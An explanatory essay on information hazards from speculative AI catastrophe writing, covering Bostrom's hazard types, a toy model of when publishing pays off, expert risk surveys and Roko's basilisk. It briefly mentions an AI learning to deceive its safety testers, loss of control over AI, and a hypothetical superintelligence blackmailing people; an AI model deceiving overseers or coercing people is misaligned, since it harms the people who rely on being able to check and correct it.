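# Information hazards from speculative AI catastrophe scenarios, and how belief in superintelligence changes their weight

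## What an information hazard is, and what counts as a speculative AI scenario

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2011, and researchers in biosecurity and AI safety have since adopted it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a standard example. The sequence is accurate and useful to scientists, but someone could also use it to start an epidemic.

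People who describe how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe face the complaint that the description itself does harm. It might distress readers, attract people to the technology it warns against, unsettle investors, or end up in the text from which AI models learn how to behave. The disputed writings range from an argument posted to a web forum in 2010 to a public warning in September 2026. How much weight the complaint deserves depends partly on what a given text contains and on how likely AI is to far exceed human ability. Informed people disagree widely about that likelihood.

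### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Information can harm people directly, as bad news does, or help someone cause harm. Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. For example, a patient who wrongly believes a drug is safe may take it. He catalogued harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

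Convergence Analysis, a research group, published *What are information hazards?* in 2020 to clear up misunderstandings of the concept. A hazard is a risk, and people judge risks beforehand. According to the guide, somebody who writes about a technology that looks dangerous may therefore create an information hazard, even if the technology later turns out to be harmless. In the discussion below the guide, its author added that a risk of some harm differs from harm on balance, so information can be hazardous and still worth publishing. Bostrom similarly wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, since ignorance has its own dangers.

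### The types that matter for AI

Bostrom named about thirty types of hazard, a few of which recur in arguments about AI. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details, since the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. Once somebody has shown that such a bomb works, others have more reason to try.

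An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public. Anyone looking for a way to do damage has countless options, and other people's worries narrow the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioterror programme. Both examples closely parallel the charge that warnings about AI advertise it, although they involve adversaries, and most readers of an AI scenario are not adversaries. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher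 tried to ban it.

People also copy what they see, so a bad model can cause harm, which Bostrom calls a template hazard. He cites the wave of suicides among young men that followed Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. A vivid account can also evoke harmful states of mind that a dry one would not. Bostrom calls this an evocation hazard.

Some information harms the person who learns it. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news on days when he planned to watch a replay of a football match, to avoid spoilers, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints. A less innocent example is blackmail, which works only if the target knows about the threat, so learning of it puts the target in the blackmailer's power. Some people use "information hazard" only for harms of this kind. Convergence Analysis objects to that usage because the most worrying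 hazards threaten people other than the one who knows the information.

Information can also cause harm through social norms and markets. People tend to behave honestly where they expect honesty from others, so even an accurate report of widespread corruption can make corruption worse. Bostrom calls this a norm hazard, and he extends the idea to cases where people copy each other's choices without knowing the reasons for them. In his example, rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a two-in-three chance of remembering the correct way. The third driver sees that the first two turned the same way, trusts their choice over his own memory, and follows them, as does everyone behind him. If the first two drivers were both wrong, which happens one time in nine, every fan gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival.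 If thick fog had kept the drivers from seeing the car ahead, about two-thirds of the fans would have arrived. Economists have proposed the same mechanism, called an information cascade, to explain fads in finance.

Bostrom's list also includes an information system hazard, in which certain inputs make a computer system behave badly. In 2011 he had viruses and corrupted data in mind. The description also fits a modern language model, which learns by predicting a large body of text.

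### Superintelligence, the singularity and degrees of belief

Many AI catastrophe scenarios depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In October 2025, scientists and other public figures called for a prohibition on developing it, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). According to the preamble to their *Statement on Superintelligence*, many leading AI companies have stated the goal of building systems in the coming decade that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...".

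The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is one way such systems might arrive. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, and Chalmers made it more rigorous in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis from 2010. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one again. Chalmers divides the argument into steps: human-level AI will exist, probably within centuries; AI somewhat beyond human level will follow within decades; and after that will come AI as far above the cleverest people as people are above mice. Each step holds unless something intervenes, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. A person can believe in superintelligence without believing in the singularity,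 for instance by expecting slow progress through ordinary human research.

An academic journal published twenty-six commentaries on the article. By Chalmers's rough count, four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. AI has advanced enormously since then, but the disagreement continues.

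A credence is the strength of a person's belief, expressed as a probability, so somebody who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A prior is the credence a person holds before new evidence or argument arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a standing dispute about which priors are reasonable. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is internally consistent, while objective Bayesians also want people to spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. On the subjective view, two people can read the same AI scenario, reason without any mistake, and still disagree widely because their priors were far apart. There are no past cases of superintelligence to help bring their credences closer. They will therefore also differ on how dangerous the text looks.

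### When nobody knows whether the claim is true

Bostrom's definition covers true information, but the catastrophes in AI scenarios have not happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those already observed. A speculative scenario describes an event of the second kind. "Speculative" here refers to the state of the evidence and leaves open whether the scenario is plausible.

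*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It counts job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks and catastrophe from superintelligence as speculative, and it treats talk of the speculative risks as an ideological distraction. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, argue that analysts who infer future risks only from past disasters will miss unprecedented ones, so someone should write down imagined disasters.

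American insurers must by law estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time of day, the wind and the districts downwind. The scenario did not have to be based on a real attack, because the purpose of the exercise was to find out what such an attack would cost.

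A scenario like this contains several claims. The date and the street corner may be invented, but it may still be true that such an attack is possible and that each step would lead to the next as described. Similarly, an AI scenario could be badly wrong as a forecast and still contain a workable idea for misusing AI, which would be an information hazard in Bostrom's strict sense. Other harms do not require any part of the scenario to be true. Readers imitated Werther, for example, even though he was a character in a novel.

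Many claims cannot yet be shown to be true or false. People judge a hazard before any harm occurs, so they can ask what harm a claim might do before they know whether it is true. People discussing AI scenarios stretch Bostrom's term to cover such claims. This is a problem because false claims also do harm and call for a different remedy.

Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, distinguishes claims that are already clearly false from claims still in dispute, where one side must turn out to be wrong. His example of a clear falsehood is the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). A survey the year before had counted 45 such projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI. The disputed claims matter more for AI scenarios. For example,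 Bostrom has argued that an AI could learn to deceive its safety testers before they realised it was unsafe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the testers to find out first. A developer who believed the wrong one about a particular system would misjudge the danger of going ahead with it.

Developers might build a superintelligence on mistaken ideas and cause a catastrophe. Baum adds that mistaken fears might also stop them from building a well-designed one that would have prevented some other catastrophe. He recommends correcting false claims by explaining fully what is wrong, what is right and why. But it is better to stop the claims from spreading, because corrections work poorly. In one type of experiment, psychologists told people a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, then explained that there had been no chemicals. The subjects accepted the correction but still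 named the chemicals as the cause.

When a hazardous truth calls for a response, that response is usually restraint, which means publishing less, later, or to fewer people. Restraint can conflict with correcting false claims. A good rebuttal repeats the claim and discusses it at length, which someone worried about an attention hazard wants to avoid, but silence leaves a false claim unchallenged. When it is unknown whether a scenario is true, people who believe it and think it dangerous to repeat will ask for quiet, while people who think it is nonsense will want to rebut it publicly. The two remedies sometimes coincide. Bostrom notes that when partial information causes the harm, the best response may be to supply more information.

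### General claims, detailed scenarios and technical knowledge

A general claim that AI may be catastrophic reveals almost nothing. The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions possible outcomes from economic obsolescence to human extinction but does not explain how any of them would happen. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk in 2023. The idea that AI may be catastrophic is already well publicised, but Bostrom warns that further discussion of a well-known idea can still do harm by making it more prominent.

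A detailed scenario sets out a course of events, often with dates and named actors. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists among the sources for its own scenarios of people losing control of AI. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write such scenarios regularly and insurance underwriters to independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They expect this to calm some fears as well as raise others, because underwriters will assign a low probability to an implausible story once it is spelled out. But detail also increases the hazard, because it makes the story more vivid and easier to imitate, and may give readers an idea they had not thought of.

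Technical knowledge helps someone build or misuse AI. Examples include a method for making models more capable and a way around their safeguards. For biology, Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much capacity for harm a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, and being most concerned about information that would be hardest to discover. The same test works for AI, and a scenario that only describes what an AI might do will usually add little capacity for harm.

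Even here, withholding information has drawbacks. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They left out the genetic sequence so that no one could use it to make the toxin. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment, and it was harder to find out how serious the danger was. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, contrary to the original report.

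### Routes to harm

Speculative writing about AI might do harm by several routes, and one text can take more than one of them.

- Through the reader: an argument may distress the person who understands it or, if the argument is sound, expose that person to a threat that ignorance would have kept away.
- Through builders of AI: a warning that a technology would be immensely powerful may persuade some people to build it, or to build it faster.
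- Through AI models trained on the text: a model that learns from descriptions of AI behaving badly may come to behave that way itself.
- Through markets: investors may sell because of a scenario, and others may then sell because they see prices falling.
- Through public fear: alarm may make people miserable or push them into rash decisions, whether or not the catastrophe ever comes.

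## How belief in superintelligence changes the weight of a hazard

Some of these harms can happen even if superintelligence never arrives, but the main benefit of a warning depends on the danger being real. Two people who agree about a text's effects may therefore disagree about publishing it if only one of them thinks superintelligence is likely.

### A simple model of the decision to publish

The formula below is an illustration. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

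Net value of publishing = p(Bs − Hs) + (B0 − H0)

Here p is the probability a person assigns to superintelligence arriving. Bs and Hs are the benefit and harm that the text brings only if superintelligence arrives, and B0 and H0 are those it brings either way. All four can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one. If the total is above zero, the person expects publication to do more good than harm.

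Suppose somebody has written a scenario in which developers lose control of an AI. If superintelligence is on its way, the scenario will prompt precautions worth 100 (Bs), but it will also tempt some readers to join the race to build it, which does 40 of harm (Hs). Either way it will frighten people, which does 3 of harm (H0), and it has no other benefit (B0 is zero). For a reader whose credence in superintelligence is p, the net value of publishing is 60p − 3, which is zero at 5 per cent. A reader at 1 per cent gets −2.4 and opposes publication, while a reader at 20 per cent gets +9 and favours it, even though they agree completely about what the text would do.

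Belief in superintelligence can also strengthen the case against publishing. Suppose the scenario contains a new method for training more capable models, which raises Hs to 140. The text would then do more harm than good if superintelligence comes. Both readers should oppose publication, the believer more strongly, with a total of −11 against the sceptic's −3.4. If the method also has everyday uses worth 5 (B0), the sceptic's total becomes +1.6 and the believer's −6. The break-even credence is again 5 per cent, but now the sceptic should favour publication and the believer should oppose it. A higher credence gives more weight to both the good and the harm the text would do in a world with superintelligence.

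The size of Bs depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose a warning is worth 500 if superintelligence would otherwise end in catastrophe, and nothing if it would go well anyway. Somebody who thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe gets the original Bs of 100. Somebody who puts the chance at 2 per cent gets 10, which is less than the original Hs of 40, and so should oppose publication even if certain that superintelligence is coming. Such an optimist would count delay among the harms. Nielsen (2023), who worries about the risk himself, accepts in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that slowing AI down could do humanity great harm if the worriers are wrong.

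Setting B0 at zero assumes that a warning is useless without superintelligence, which many people would dispute. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that does not require superintelligence. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions. Cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons and unemployment could still make one another worse until civilisation could not recover. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. If the scenario in the first example also helped people prepare for such a crisis, raising B0 to 2, the break-even credence would fall from 5 to about 1.7 per cent. With B0 above 3, even somebody who ruled out superintelligence would favour publication.

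H0 can also be large. Nielsen gives the example of instructions that would let almost anyone cheaply build an antimatter bomb. Such instructions would be a disaster with or without superintelligence. In the first example, publishing isn't justified at any credence once H0 exceeds 60.

### How a text changes a reader's credence

A text may change its readers' credence in the risk it describes. Under Bayes' rule, a reader's new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times more likely if the risk is real raises those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The same evidence raises a credence of 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to 96 per cent.

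All three readers gave the evidence the same weight, although the sceptic's credence barely changed and the middle reader's changed by fifteen points. If the claim is that superintelligence is coming, and the break-even credence is 5 per cent as in the first example, the evidence changes the decision about whether to publish only for readers who started between about 1.7 and 5 per cent.

A likelihood ratio of three is generous for a piece of speculative writing. Nielsen points out that a story can be compelling without being true, like many stories about faster-than-light travel. If a skilled writer could produce an equally gripping scenario whether or not the risk was real, the ratio is one, and reading the scenario shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. A scenario deserves more weight if it contains something that would be hard to produce if the risk weren't real, such as an experimental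 result.

Arguments can also change people's minds without new facts, because most people have not thought through what they already know. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the debate as layers of objections and rejoinders. In January 2025 his own main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anybody. He now counts this among the arguments that come to mind first and have well-known answers. A reader who has never seen those answers may learn a lot from them.

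*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured this kind of effect at Harvard. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience. Eighty-nine people completed the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Going by these averages, they treated what they heard as about 1.3 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not.

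Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups started from similar estimates, so their priors do not explain the difference. Familiarity might, because someone who already knows an argument has already taken it into account and should not count it twice.

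The audience had chosen to come, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people may feel pressure to agree with a talk they have just heard. The survey also cannot show that anyone's views became more accurate. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's, so the people who knew least were the most affected. A published scenario may well affect its readers unevenly too.

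Most of the audience did not change their minds, which fits Nielsen's impression that people in this debate rarely change their minds about anything but small things. Some people also avoid the arguments. Gowers put off reading about the subject because he feared having to accept moral responsibilities he did not want. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without working to reduce the risk. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

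### What readers can infer from missing scenarios

Some scenarios go unpublished because the people who thought of them judged them too dangerous. Nielsen explains that this makes the risk hard to argue about, because the most direct way to show that AI could cause extinction is to describe in convincing detail how it would happen. The more convincing the description, the closer it comes to a set of instructions. He recalls an AI investor complaining that people who predict doom never give convincing details. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

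For most dangers, such as meteor strikes and natural pandemics, a lack of detailed scenarios would be a reasonable argument against the risk. Nielsen says this argument is not especially compelling for AI catastrophe, since people have good reasons not to provide such scenarios.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is real, and notices that nobody has published a convincing, detailed scenario. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody has worked one out by now if the risk is real, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody has come up with one that merely looks convincing if it is not. If people always publish what they find, the chance of seeing nothing is 20 per cent when the risk is real and 90 per cent when it is not. The absence is therefore strong evidence against the risk, and should lower the reader's credence from 10 to 2.4 per cent.

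Now suppose that people who work out such a scenario keep it private nine times out of ten. The chance of seeing nothing becomes 92 per cent if the risk is real and 99 per cent if it is not. Because those figures are so close, seeing nothing is weak evidence against the risk, and the reader's credence should fall only to 9.4 per cent.

A reader who does not know that people are withholding scenarios will make the first calculation when the second is correct. If the break-even credence is 5 per cent, this mistake also moves the reader from supporting publication to opposing it. Secrecy can therefore increase support for secrecy, because people who have not seen the arguments will see less reason to risk publishing them. The effect is worse if writers publish only their weaker scenarios, since readers will refute those and think they have dealt with the subject.

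Even so, the absence of scenarios is never evidence for the risk. In the second calculation the credence still falls slightly, and it cannot rise above the original 10 per cent however much people withhold. Somebody who claims to know an argument too dangerous to share may be telling the truth, but listeners learn almost nothing from the claim unless they have another reason to trust that person's judgement.

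Detailed scenarios might also be missing because nobody can write them. Nielsen notes that if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, that route by definition doesn't require superhuman intelligence. If this lowers the chance that somebody would have found a convincing scenario for a real risk from 80 to 20 per cent, the reader's credence should fall only to about 9 per cent, even if nobody is hiding anything. Nielsen's point also means that the details people can supply will tend to describe dangers that exist without superintelligence, which add to H0 in the model.

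### How far apart people's credences are

Most surveys ask about catastrophe rather than superintelligence itself. Their figures combine a person's credence in very advanced AI with that person's view of what it would do, so they are not values of p. The wording of the questions also varies a great deal between surveys.

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in 2023, among 2,778 AI researchers. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article in *Scientific American*, reported the familiar complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms. AI Impacts answered in its *FAQ* that it had asked everyone who completed the survey two differently worded questions about such outcomes. There were four versions of the question in all, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

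Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that began with more than 300 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. For an earlier project, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds.

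| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
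| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% in the concerned group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | A given AI risk leads to catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

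Much of the variation in estimates comes from differing definitions of catastrophe. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so LEAP's experts can consistently consider an event on that scale likely and the death of a tenth of humanity unlikely. Newspapers can report either estimate as the risk of AI catastrophe.

The LEAP forecasts also allow a rough estimate of how much depends on belief in very capable AI. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it is only a capable assistant. Someone who accepts the experts' median forecasts for both scenarios and gives the rapid one a 10 per cent chance should put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.8 per cent. At an 80 per cent chance, the risk is 8.4 per cent, three times as high. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration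 gave estimates that differed more than 150-fold. The outcomes are not identical, but such a large gap suggests that the two groups also disagreed about what advanced AI would do.

Experts also disagree about the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts predicted far slower progress than AI company leaders, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Kestin and Soares mention that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters in 2021 had expected.

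Estimates from well-known individuals range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneers Yann LeCun at under 0.01 per cent and Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent and Yudkowsky at over 95 per cent. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99 per cent for the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Their estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure of over 10 per cent in September 2026 for the killing of all humans within a decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic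 researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without giving a number.

People can also give a catastrophe a substantial probability when asked, yet spend little time worrying about it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers suggested that existential threat was not the main concern. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5 per cent chance and name disinformation as the greater worry. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which over half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping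 the development of the most advanced AI.

AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent and do little to settle the disagreement among people.

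### The objection that these numbers are guesses

Hinton himself said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls this effect "illusory objectivity". He compares AI forecasts with 1970s computer models that predicted disaster from population growth. He also draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that turning a political choice into a technical calculation excludes people who have to live with the result.

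These are good reasons not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But people who refuse to name a number still have to make a judgement. In the first example, anybody who publishes is acting as though superintelligence were at least 5 per cent likely, and anybody who objects on balance is acting as though it were less likely. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it. A rough figure is often enough, since readers who put the probability at 15 per cent reach the same verdict as those who put it at 95 per cent. Recht's point about exclusion is harder to answer, because how to weigh people's distress against a possible catastrophe is a question of values, on which forecasters have no special authority.

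Track records have not yet shown whose forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. A clear difference would have helped in judging between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, because the sceptics were mostly superforecasters and the concerned participants were all specialists. Accuracy over three years is also only weak evidence about forecasts for the end of the century.

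Nielsen has a different complaint about "p(doom)", the common shorthand for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. He calls it a conceptual hazard, an idea that leads people into mistakes merely by being used. The outcome depends on people's choices, yet he kept hearing employees of AI companies quote their p(doom) as if they had no influence over it. Forecasters can partly avoid this mistake by making their estimates conditional, as LEAP does with its slow and rapid scenarios. The p in the model also needs a condition, because a warning might prevent or hasten superintelligence. It has to mean the credence that superintelligence comes if the text stays unpublished. Any effect of the text on whether or when superintelligence comes then counts among the benefits and harms.

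### The dispute over conservative standards of evidence

Many scientists give little weight to an abstract argument until data support it. For them, the likelihood ratio of an AI scenario is close to one, and reading a hundred scenarios barely changes their beliefs. Some may not have a real credence in catastrophe, even if they give a number in a survey.

This attitude has some historical support. Nielsen grew up in the 1970s and 1980s expecting nuclear war and alarmed by overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Many of the worst predictions did not come true. But the ozone hole became less of a threat because governments responded to the warnings by agreeing the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen observes that any sufficiently strong argument for a catastrophe is likely to make people prevent it. If physicists in the early 1940s had proved that a nuclear explosion would set the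 atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. A successful warning can therefore later look like a false alarm, which makes it hard to count how many past warnings were really false.

People on the other side reply that a conservative forecast differs from a conservative decision. An engineer building a flood wall cautiously assumes that the river might flood the town, even if a forecaster who has never seen it happen cautiously predicts that it won't. They conclude that someone unsure about superintelligence should prepare for it without waiting for proof.

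Caution does not clearly favour publishing, though, because nobody can withdraw a text once it has spread. A sceptic who refuses to count a warning's unproven benefits also cannot count the unproven risk that it helps bring about superintelligence. In the first example, this removes both the benefit of 100 from precautions and the harm of 40 from a faster race. That leaves only the effects researchers can observe, which are the fear the scenario causes among readers and any everyday benefits.

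### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Gowers works out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but the same method gives over 8,000 lives for a reduction of one in a million. If the imagined loss is large enough, even the least likely scenario seems to take priority over everything else. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

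The model has the same weakness. Multiplying Bs and Hs in the first example by a million lowers the break-even credence from 5 per cent to one in 20 million. Almost anyone who did not rule out superintelligence entirely would then have to favour publication, regardless of the harm to readers.

The usual reply is that the probabilities in this debate are not tiny. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 per cent, and even the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent is about one in 800. People insure their houses against less likely events. This answers the objection for most people surveyed, but not for someone who shares LeCun's estimate of less than one in 10,000.

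But even a person who thinks catastrophe likely may see only a tiny probability that one text makes a difference. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and an article reduces it by a millionth of its size, the article saves about 800 lives in expectation. One vote almost never decides an election either, yet many people think voting is worthwhile. Voters, though, know roughly how votes affect the result, while someone who writes an AI scenario can only guess whether it will reduce the risk at all.

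One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and the rule fails when small risks add up. Someone who ignored 10,000 independent dangers, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, would be ignoring a 63 per cent chance that at least one happens. Another remedy is to believe a claim less as its stakes rise, because anyone can invent a bigger number. That protects the man with the wallet, but it could also lead people to dismiss a real danger because it was so large.

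Vast stakes affect both sides of the calculation about whether to publish. A scenario might help to prevent extinction, but it might also help to cause it by giving somebody an idea or speeding up the race. With Hs at 140 instead of 40, multiplying both figures by a million means that almost everybody who does not rule out superintelligence has to stay silent. An author who relies on the size of the catastrophe therefore still has to give some reason to think that the text makes it less likely.

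## Roko's basilisk: an argument said to endanger its readers

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument to LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done enough to bring it about. Anyone who had never thought of this would be safe, so reading the post would put a person at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for over five years, and the argument became famous during that time.

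Roko's basilisk is named after a legendary reptile that can kill with a glance. David Langford had already used the word in a 1988 science fiction story, for an image that erases the mind of anyone who looks at it. If Roko was right, his post is like Bostrom's example of blackmail, information that harms the person who learns it. The threat depends entirely on there being a superintelligence, since nobody else would carry it out.

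### Cooperation between copies

Roko relied on an unusual theory of rational choice, which is easiest to understand through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, since it earns $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Two players who reason this way will both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

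Now suppose that each player faces an exact copy of himself. The copies will reason identically and make the same choice, so they will get $10 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they defect. Cooperating looks better. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, each copy should still defect, because only the effects of a choice count and neither copy's choice causes the other's. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed instead that an agent should choose as though deciding the result of the reasoning that both copies carry out, which leads it to cooperate.

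The copies don't have to be perfect. Oesterheld, who studies decision theory, describes the view that people should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Suppose the two players' choices match with probability q. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 10q dollars on average and defecting earns 15 − 14q dollars, so cooperating is better when q is above 62.5 per cent.

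The players don't have to act at the same time either. In Newcomb's problem, a nearly perfect predictor offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so a follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000. A follower of Yudkowsky's theory takes only the closed box and usually gets the million. The choice usually matches the prediction, even though it can't change it, because the predictor has worked out how the player reasons.

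### From cooperation to blackmail

Roko noticed that the same connection between an earlier and a later agent seems to allow threats. LessWrong's wiki article on the affair explains this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but has an exact copy of the code he will run. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave him the money.

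If Bob followed causal decision theory, he could not blackmail Alice. She would already have made her choice by the time he existed, so he would gain nothing by punishing her, and she could see this in his code. Under Yudkowsky's theory, Bob can treat Alice's accurate model of him as a kind of copy of himself. His policy and her prediction of it are then correlated, like the two prisoners' choices.

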